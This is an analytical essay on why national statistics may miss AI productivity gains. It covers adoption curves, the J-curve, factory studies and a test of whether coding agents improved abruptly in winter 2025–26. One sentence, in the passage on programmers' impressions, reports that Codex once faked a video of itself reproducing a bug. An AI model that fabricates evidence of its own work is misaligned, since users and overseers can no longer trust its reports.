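If adoption rises from 10% in year 0 to 90% in year 10, *k* is 0.44. Adoption grows fastest at the halfway point, by *k*/4, or 11 percentage points, a year. At that point, the ingredient adds 0.11 × 6, or about 0.7 percentage points, to annual productivity growth.

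| Years | Adoption | Added to growth each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 10% to 21% | 0.33 points |
| 2 to 4 | 21% to 39% | 0.54 points |
| 4 to 6 | 39% to 61% | 0.65 points |
| 6 to 8 | 61% to 79% | 0.54 points |
| 8 to 10 | 79% to 90% | 0.33 points |

Even this estimate may be too high. If the economy needs the faster work and the slower work in fixed proportions, the total gain is 4.8% instead of 6%, and the peak is about 0.5 percentage points a year.

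Ordinary variation can easily hide an effect of this size. US productivity grew by 3.0% in 2024, according to CME Group's *US*, a summary of official data. It grew by 2.1% in 2025, according to Used Car News' *Productivity Increased in Q4*, which reproduces the official release. Growth slowed by 0.9 percentage points, which is more than the boost from the ingredient in its best year.

Waiting for more data helps little. If annual growth varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 point, a ten-year average has a margin of error of about 0.6 points either way, even if the analyst knows the old trend exactly. The ingredient adds an average of 0.48 points to annual growth over those ten years, so its effect would probably still be within the margin of error when adoption was almost complete.

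A 30% improvement that arrived overnight would be obvious in a trial of people using it. In national statistics, it would look small and gradual, because it affects only a small share of work and adoption is spread over a decade. These statistics can therefore refute a forecast that the whole economy will jump within a year, but not a forecast that AI will suddenly become more useful to its users.

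### Investment that the statistics miss

National statistics can also get the direction of a change wrong. Firms that adopt a new technology spend time on training, new software and reorganization. These investments are valuable, but statisticians often don't count them as output because the firm never sells them. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue that measured productivity growth is too low while firms are making these hidden investments and too high later, when the investments pay off. They call this dip and rise the *J-curve*.

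For example, a firm of 100 workers normally sells 100 units a year. In year 1, ten workers stop making units and redesign the business around AI, which creates a hidden asset worth 10 units. In year 2, everyone returns to production. The redesign contributes 11 units, a 10% return on the 10 units invested, and then becomes obsolete. The AI itself adds another 5 units.

| | Before | Year 1 | Year 2 |
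|---|---|---|---|
| Units sold | 100 | 90 | 116 |
| Hidden asset created | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Units due to the hidden asset | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| Measured productivity (units sold per worker) | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.16 |
| True productivity | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.05 |

To calculate true productivity, we count the asset as output in year 1 and subtract its contribution in year 2, when it is an input. The true gain from AI is 5%, but a simple comparison of year 2 with year 1 would show a jump of 29%. A J-curve can therefore exaggerate a step as well as hide one, so a before-and-after test should take its first reading before firms start to reorganize.

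The same logic applies to a whole economy. In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) derive the error in the growth of *total factor productivity*, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. For a single kind of capital, and with simpler symbols than theirs, the equation is:

True growth − measured growth = (*m* − 1) × *s* × (*i* − *k*)

Here *m* is the total value created by each dollar of visible investment, including hidden assets, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. The growth rate of visible investment is *i*, and *k* now stands for the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each dollar spent on AI systems comes with two dollars of hidden investment, so *m* is 3. If visible investment is 2% of output and growing by 30% a year, while the capital stock grows by 10%, measured growth is too low by 0.8 percentage points (2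 × 0.02 × 0.20). If visible investment later reaches 4% of output and its growth slows to 5%, while the capital stock grows by 15%, measured growth is too high by 0.8 points.

The hardest number to find is *m*. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate it from the stock market, assuming that investors can see the value of assets that accountants miss. In their regressions, each dollar of accumulated research and development was associated with $1.85 to $2.98 of market value. After adjusting for hidden assets related to computers and software, they estimate that US total factor productivity was 15.9% above the official level at the end of 2017.

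This method depends on investors being right. If they are too optimistic about AI, or expect a company to earn monopoly profits, the company's high share price will look like hidden investment. The estimate for AI was much less firm than the one for software. Using figures for 2016 and 2017, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that AI could explain the whole slowdown in US economic growth only if each visible dollar of AI investment came with between $2.70 and $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this plausible for 2017 but not for earlier years. In a later version of the working paper, they describe AI's effects on measured productivity as "small but growing".

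### Short-run losses in American factories

Better evidence about AI comes from individual factories. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the US Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about AI and linked the answers to official data on their output, workers and equipment. The surveys covered 2017 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so the technology was mostly prediction software, machine vision and robots. A companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026), reports that 22.8% of plants used AI in 2021.

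McElheran and colleagues estimated the early effect in three ways. Each result is for an increase in AI use of one standard deviation.

| Comparison | Productivity |
|---|---|
| Plants with similar equipment, staff and management in 2021 | 1.3% lower |
| The same firms in 2012 and 2017 | About 2% lower |
| Plants that used AI only because they didn't lack AI expertise | About 44% lower |

The third estimate is much larger partly because it applies to unusual plants. McElheran and colleagues compared plants whose managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier with plants whose managers didn't, and attributed the difference in productivity to AI. The result applies only to marginal adopters, the plants whose use of AI depended on this barrier, which make up about 3% of the sample. AI use was only about 8% higher in plants without the barrier, so the calculation greatly magnifies any other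 difference between the two groups. Their checks mostly support the method, but 44% is still a poor guide to what a typical factory would lose.

The losses seem to have been real, not just a failure to count hidden assets. Plants that adopted AI had more half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut their workforces. Older plants had the largest losses. They also dropped management practices that had worked well, such as telling all employees the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the older plants' losses.

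Firms that were using AI by 2017 grew faster in sales, employment and output per worker over the next four years. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use went with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. This fits the rising part of a J-curve, but the evidence is weaker than for the dip, because firms that chose AI early may already have been preparing to expand and the later results include only firms that survived. If ten of 100 equal-sized adopters fail and the other 90 grow by 5%, the survivors' results show growth even though the group's total output has fallen by 5.5%.

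The surveys also didn't record when each firm adopted AI, so McElheran and colleagues can't say how long the dip lasts. A test that ended one year after adoption could easily have found a loss at a firm that later gained.

### The dispute over US productivity

US output per hour grew at an annualized rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The actual rise in the quarter was about 0.9%, which would compound to 3.6% if it continued for a year. Output per hour was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019.

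Some economists credit AI with part of this improvement. A January 2026 ColoradoBiz report, *US third quarter productivity growth unrevised*, cites the view that investment in AI was raising output while hiring slowed. Batten's *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* dates the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and puts growth from then until late 2025 at 2.7% a year.

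That timing is a problem for the AI explanation. Very few firms could have reorganized around ChatGPT within weeks, and on an S-curve the earliest adopters add the least to growth. If AI were the main cause, growth should have increased as more people used it. Instead, growth fell from 3.0% in 2024 to 2.1% in 2025, and was still 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026. The period being compared with 2007–2019 starts even earlier, about three years before ChatGPT.

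Investment in AI can also raise output before anyone uses AI productively, because building a data centre counts as output even if its computers sit idle. Slower hiring doesn't prove that software is replacing people either. If a firm has nine workers who produce 10 units each and a trainee who produces 5, average output per worker rises from 9.5 to 10 when the trainee leaves, though nobody is working better. Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) raises the opposite possibility, that weak hiring is holding productivity back.

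None of this rules out an AI effect. About 41% of US workers were using generative AI at work by November 2025. If it saved each of them 5% of their time and they used all of that time productively, the total gain would be about 2%, or 0.7 percentage points a year over three years. That would equal the whole improvement on 2007–2019. If it saved them only 1%, the gain would be too small to notice. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity, which makes a smaller gain more likely.

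Single quarters can't settle the dispute, partly because the official figures change so much.

| Quarter | First estimate | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% | 5.2% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% | 2.1% |

A comparison of industries would be more informative. In the 1920s, productivity growth increased in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and David and Wright found that output per unit of capital rose most where electrification had gone furthest. A similar pattern should be visible for AI. So far, the improvement has come from outside manufacturing. According to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*, output per hour grew by only 0.3% a year in manufacturing from the end of 2019 to late 2025, against 2.0% in business as a whole. This fits a technology used mainly in offices, but also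 many other explanations. To attribute the improvement to AI, an analyst would need to show that productivity growth increased more in the industries that use AI most, and that this difference didn't already exist before 2023.

### Keeping the J-curve from excusing everything

The J-curve can make a forecast that AI will raise productivity impossible to disprove. Supporters can count a rise in productivity as success, and explain flat or falling productivity by saying that firms are still on the downward part of the curve.

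The theory also limits how large a gain unmeasured investment can hide, because that investment takes resources, usually the time of people who would otherwise be producing. If a firm's staff spend 2% of their hours on training and reorganization, the uncounted assets are worth roughly 2% of its output, which is too little to hide a 10% gain. Disruption of the kind McElheran and colleagues found could hide more, but it should have other visible effects, such as delays or stocks of unfinished work.

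The longer someone blames hidden investment for low measured growth, the larger the rise in visible spending they have to show. In the whole-economy example, measured growth was 0.8 points too low because investment was growing by 30% a year and the capital stock by only 10%. Suppose investment keeps growing at that pace while output is flat and capital loses 15% of its value each year. After five years, the stock is growing by 26% a year, so the error has shrunk to 0.6 points, but visible investment has risen from 2% to more than 7% of output.

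A forecaster who expects a J-curve should therefore make three predictions before the results come in. For a firm adopting AI with long-term memory, they might be:

- During the first year, staff spend at least 5% of their hours on training and redesigning their work, according to time records.
- By the end of the third year, firms that adopted in the first six months have gained more than similar firms that adopted a year later.
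- By then, the early adopters' output per hour, adjusted for quality and the cost of AI, is at least 10% above its level before they started to reorganize, relative to similar firms without the ingredient.

If the hours were never spent, there was no dip to recover from. If they were spent but the gain doesn't appear by the third year, the forecast has failed, even if productivity improves later for some other reason. The analyst should count firms that closed or abandoned the technology, because the remaining firms would almost inevitably show a recovery.

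If each new AI model makes last year's staff training and software obsolete, a firm may keep starting new J-curves before the old ones pay off. This could explain years of disappointing productivity, but the unmeasured assets would then have been worth less than they cost. No large gain would be missing from the statistics, because most of the gain would never have arrived.

### How fast AI might spread

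The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that the speed at which people, organizations and institutions change will limit AI's economic effects. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption as separate stages, and a better model speeds up only part of this process. Hospitals and other organizations where mistakes can be dangerous also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor consider electrification a good guide to AI and expect even a large step in capability to produce gradual economic change.

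AI will probably spread faster than electricity did. Firms don't need new buildings or power lines, because a provider can deliver a new model over the internet to computers that workers already have. AI can also write some of the software needed to connect it to a firm's systems. New firms, which have no old processes to dismantle, can take business from slow ones. Generative AI reached 41% of US workers within three years of ChatGPT's release, while electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory drive power nearly two decades after factories first used them.

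That comparison favors AI because trying a chatbot is much easier than converting a factory. A worker who uses AI to draft emails within an unchanged process is like a factory owner who attached an electric motor to the old shafts. The equivalent of unit drive would be redesigning a firm's work around AI, which adoption surveys rarely measure. McElheran told MIT Sloan that AI "isn't plug-and-play", which matches her results for older plants.

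The disagreement greatly affects what a step would look like. In the table, the ingredient is the same as before, worth 6% of output when everyone has it, and only the speed of adoption varies.

| Time from 10% to 90% adoption | Added to productivity growth in the best year |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 3.0 points |
| 5 years | 1.3 points |
| 10 years | 0.7 points |
| 29 years (factory electrification) | 0.2 points |

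A rise of 3 points would stand out in national data. A rise of 0.2 points would be invisible.

Both views may be right about different ingredients. A firm that has never used AI agents may need years to decide what they can safely do, reorganize its teams and train people to check the results. A firm that already relies on them can get a better model through a product update, much as a factory with unit drive could replace one motor with a better one. Later ingredients could therefore affect output much faster than earlier ones, at least at firms that have already reorganized. A forecaster can allow for this by measuring time from each firm's adoption instead of from the public release, and by giving the effect months to appear among existing users and years among newcomers.

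## A complete test: coding agents in the winter of 2025–26

A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes, runs and corrects code by itself. Many programmers say that these agents improved abruptly around the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, made the best-known version of this claim in a February post quoted by Willison (2026), writing that agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". He said the claim came with "a number of asterisks", and credited the change to better models that could keep going through long tasks.

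According to The Decoder, Karpathy was sceptical in October, but by January he thought that agents, particularly Claude and Codex, had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence". In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, his example was a video-analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes, which he said would have taken him a whole weekend three months earlier.

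Other programmers noticed the change at other times. *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, describes large improvements in summer 2025 and again in December and January. The writer estimates that agents helped with 20% of his coding effort in August and about 60% after the winter. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* reports heavy use by mid-to-late 2025, even though Codex had once faked a video of itself reproducing a bug. METR's 2025 trial showed that programmers' impressions are a poor guide to the size of a gain, so the claim needs other evidence.

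### Choosing the date and the threshold

There are four plausible arrival dates:

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Preview of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | February 2025 |
| General release of Claude Code, and launch of OpenAI's Codex agent | May 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 |

Karpathy's wording fits Opus 4.5 best, because Anthropic released it a week before December. The earlier dates would fit a claim about when people first got access to agents, and Opus 4.6 came out after he had changed his mind.

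He gave no size for the jump. The memory forecast required usefulness to reach at least twice its earlier trend, with a first reading after six months. The same rule can be used here, with the first reading in late May 2026. Nobody chose this rule for this test before the results were known, so the conclusion also has to hold for other reasonable choices of trend.

### Longer tasks, on trend

METR's 50% time horizon rose from 214 minutes for GPT-5, in August 2025, to 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6. That is 1.75 doublings in 182 days, or one every 104 days. Extending METR's two earlier trends from GPT-5 gives about 9 hours (doubling every 131 days) and 15 hours (doubling every 89 days), so the Opus 4.6 result lies between them.

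Only the Opus 4.6 figure includes METR's March correction of up to 20%. If the correction lowered GPT-5's horizon by the full 20%, the doubling time would be 88 days, still close to the earlier trend.

This is only weak evidence against a jump, because the margin of error for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The true doubling time could therefore have been anywhere from 43 days to a year.

### Anthropic's revenue

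Anthropic's revenue run rate was $1 billion in January 2025, $5 billion in August and $7 billion in October (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic acquires Bun*). It was $9 billion at the end of the year and $47 billion in late May 2026 (Patience, 2026, *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). If it had kept growing at its 2025 pace of ninefold a year, it would have reached about $22.5 billion by late May. The actual figure was 2.1 times that, so the claim narrowly passes the test.

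Run rates can be misleading, but Anthropic has since published its quarterly revenue. The figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026), Fortune (2026) and ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026), with missing quarters calculated by subtraction.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
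| First quarter of 2025 | $376 million | |
| Second | $787 million | 109% |
| Third | $1,382 million | 76% |
| Fourth | $2,040 million | 48% |
| First quarter of 2026 | $4,731 million | 132% |
| Second | $11,555 million | 144% |
| Third | $16,956 million | 47% |

Growth slowed throughout 2025, surged for two quarters, and then returned to its late-2025 rate. The size of the surge depends heavily on what would have happened without it, so the next table divides actual 2026 revenue by the revenue expected under each of three trends.

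| Assumed trend | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48% growth a quarter, as in late 2025 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 76% growth a quarter, the average during 2025 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 11.9 times the same quarter a year earlier, the growth rate for 2025 as a whole | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.0 |

Measured against the first trend, revenue jumps to 2.6 times the expected level and then grows at the old pace, which is a clear level shift. Measured against the last trend, revenue hardly jumps, and the surge only makes up for a slow second half of 2025.

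Anthropic's own expectations suggest that its growth in early 2026 was a real surprise. In October 2025, the company's base case for 2026 was a run rate of $20 billion, and its higher target was $26 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Aims To Nearly Triple Its Annualized Revenue To $26 Billion* (2025). It passed both in the first five months of 2026. But the base case assumed that the run rate would grow only 2.2 times in a year, after growing about ninefold in 2025, so Anthropic may have been deliberately cautious.

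Revenue from Claude Code bears more directly on the claim. Anthropic reported a run rate of $1 billion in November 2025 and over $2.5 billion by 12 February 2026, more than double the rate at the start of the year (Anthropic, 2026). The rate on 1 January was therefore only about $1.25 billion, and most of the growth since November came in the following six weeks. A jump on the release of Opus 4.5 would have come earlier, though customers may have needed a few weeks to try the model.

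The number of weekly Claude Code users also doubled between 1 January and 12 February, so most of the new revenue must have come from having more users rather than from higher spending per user. This is good evidence that agents had become worth trying for many more people, but weak evidence of how much more useful they had become to existing users.

### Public code and the NanoGPT contest

Public code also contains far more work by agents than it did before the winter. AI Focus' *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) compares two weeks of public commits on GitHub. Claude Code made 180,000 of 27.7 million commits (0.7%) in the week of 29 September 2025 and 2.6 million of 57.8 million (4.5%) in the week of 16 March 2026. Its weekly commits grew 14-fold in 24 weeks, but two weeks of data are not enough to tell whether the growth was steady or began in December.

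Total commits rose by 30.1 million a week over the same period, and commits marked as Claude Code's made up only 8% of that rise. People may have removed the mark or used AI in other ways, so the true share is uncertain. Amplifying (2026) found an agent's mark on 20.7% of recent public pull requests in November 2026. That figure can't extend the series, because a pull request can contain many commits.

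If agents had become dependable enough for difficult technical work, they should also have begun to win contests. One is the NanoGPT speedrun, the model-training race on which METR tested its expenditure horizon. METR (2026) classified all 77 records from May 2024 to March 2026, which together cut the training time from 45 to 1.43 minutes. An AI agent shared credit with a person for four of these records, all from late 2025 and early 2026. Specialist teams had built all four agents for machine-learning research, and none was a general coding agent like Claude Code.

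METR judged none of the four contributions to be deep, though one agent found that the program had been ignoring a setting, a bug that people had missed for months. Four records are too few to show that agents have shallower ideas than people. Contributors could also have used Claude Code without crediting it, and the records leave out failed attempts.

General coding agents did better later in the year. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which Codex and Claude Code worked on a variant of the contest that counts training steps. Claude Code cut the human record by 2%, from 2,990 steps to 2,930. The two agents made about 10,000 training runs and used around 14,000 hours of computing on specialized chips, or about $28,000 at an assumed $2 an hour. They ran on later models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the result doesn't show what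 the winter's models could do.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for a change of pace around January 2026 in seven long-running efforts to improve algorithms, including NanoGPT and the chess program Stockfish. None showed a clear acceleration. Progress on NanoGPT became more regular in September 2025, after eight slow months, but that was too early to match Karpathy's date. METR did find a surge in reported software vulnerabilities, as Epoch AI had. METR notes that AI companies may be keeping better algorithms secret.

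| Measure | Before | After | Compared with the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 50% horizon | 3 h 34 min, August 2025 | 11 h 59 min, February 2026 | On trend, with a wide margin of error |
| Anthropic's run rate | $9 billion, end of 2025 | $47 billion, late May 2026 | 2.1 times |
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $2.0 billion, fourth quarter of 2025 | $11.6 billion, second quarter of 2026 | 1.2 to 2.6 times |
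| Claude Code's run rate | $1 billion, November 2025 | Over $2.5 billion, February 2026 | Too new to have a reliable trend |
| Claude Code's share of public commits | 0.7%, autumn 2025 | 4.5%, March 2026 | Unknown |
| NanoGPT progress | Slow from January to August 2025 | Regular from September 2025 | Faster, but before December |

### How a smooth trend could feel like a jump

The measures of use rose much more sharply than the measure of ability. One explanation is that agents improved steadily until delegating a long task began to save many programmers time.

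Suppose a task takes a programmer eight hours, and instructing an agent and checking its work takes three. By the earlier formula for checked work, delegation saves time only if the agent succeeds more than 37.5% of the time (3/8). The first two success rates in the table come from METR's fitted curves. The third is an estimate based on the horizon of Opus 4.6, which METR measured on a newer set of tasks.

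| Model | Success on an eight-hour task | Average time saved by delegating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 26% | −55 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43% | 26 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56% | 1 hour 29 minutes |

A programmer who follows this arithmetic would delegate no eight-hour tasks in October and all of them in December, though this would at first save only 5% of the working day. That programmer could accurately say that the agents "didn't work" in October and "work" in December, even though no new ability had arrived.

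This also explains why programmers disagree about the date. A programmer who needed only one hour to instruct the model and check its work would already have found GPT-5 worth using, while one who needed five hours would still not find Opus 4.6 worth using. If the missing ingredient had arrived on a single day, more people should have changed their minds at the same time. The explanation fits the revenue data less well, because thresholds that vary between people should spread adoption out, but Anthropic's growth was concentrated in two quarters.

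### Tools, holidays, prices and publicity

Better tools around the models probably contributed, but their timing doesn't fit well. Claude Code had been generally available since May 2025, and Anthropic's growth slowed for the rest of that year. Demirer and colleagues found that the gains of early Claude Code users rose sharply when Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests the model mattered too. But Anthropic kept improving the tool, so the fairest test would run the August and November models in the same version of Claude Code.

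Programmers had time over the holidays to try agents on their own projects. That could explain why so many changed their minds around New Year, but not two quarters of rapid revenue growth. The holidays may also have exaggerated the growth of Claude Code, because Anthropic compared February with 1 January, when many people weren't working. If use was 20% below normal that day, a doubling by February would put it only 60% above normal.

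Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by two thirds when it released Opus 4.5. That made long tasks cheaper to delegate and may have brought in customers who would have bought the older model at the new price. The cut could have raised or lowered revenue. Existing Opus customers would have paid less unless they used much more, while customers who moved up from the cheaper Sonnet models would have paid more for the same number of tokens.

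Publicity helped to spread the claim, and Karpathy's posts were part of it. But people who try a product out of curiosity tend to stop using it, and Anthropic's revenue was still growing in the third quarter. Growth had slowed by then, and Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code was nearing saturation. That would be consistent with many programmers finding agents worthwhile within the same few months, but also with a publicity campaign that had reached most of its audience.

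### Verdict

Karpathy's claim is probably right about how widely programmers used agents and wrong about how suddenly the agents improved. Use of coding agents has perhaps an 80% chance of having risen well above its earlier trend in the first half of 2026. Revenue is the best evidence for this, and the estimate would be higher if the jump in revenue didn't shrink so much when measured against the third trend.

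The most likely cause, at about 65%, is steady improvement that made delegation worthwhile for many people within a few months, helped by better tools and lower prices. There is about a 20% chance that the cause was an abrupt new ability around December, and the remaining 15% is the chance that prices, publicity or tools were the main cause. These are rough judgments, and the chance of an abrupt new ability isn't lower mainly because METR's margin of error is wide.

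Taken literally, the claim that coding agents didn't work before December is very unlikely to be true of programmers in general. Claude Code had reached an annual revenue run rate of $1 billion by November, and some developers in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, were already refusing to work without AI.
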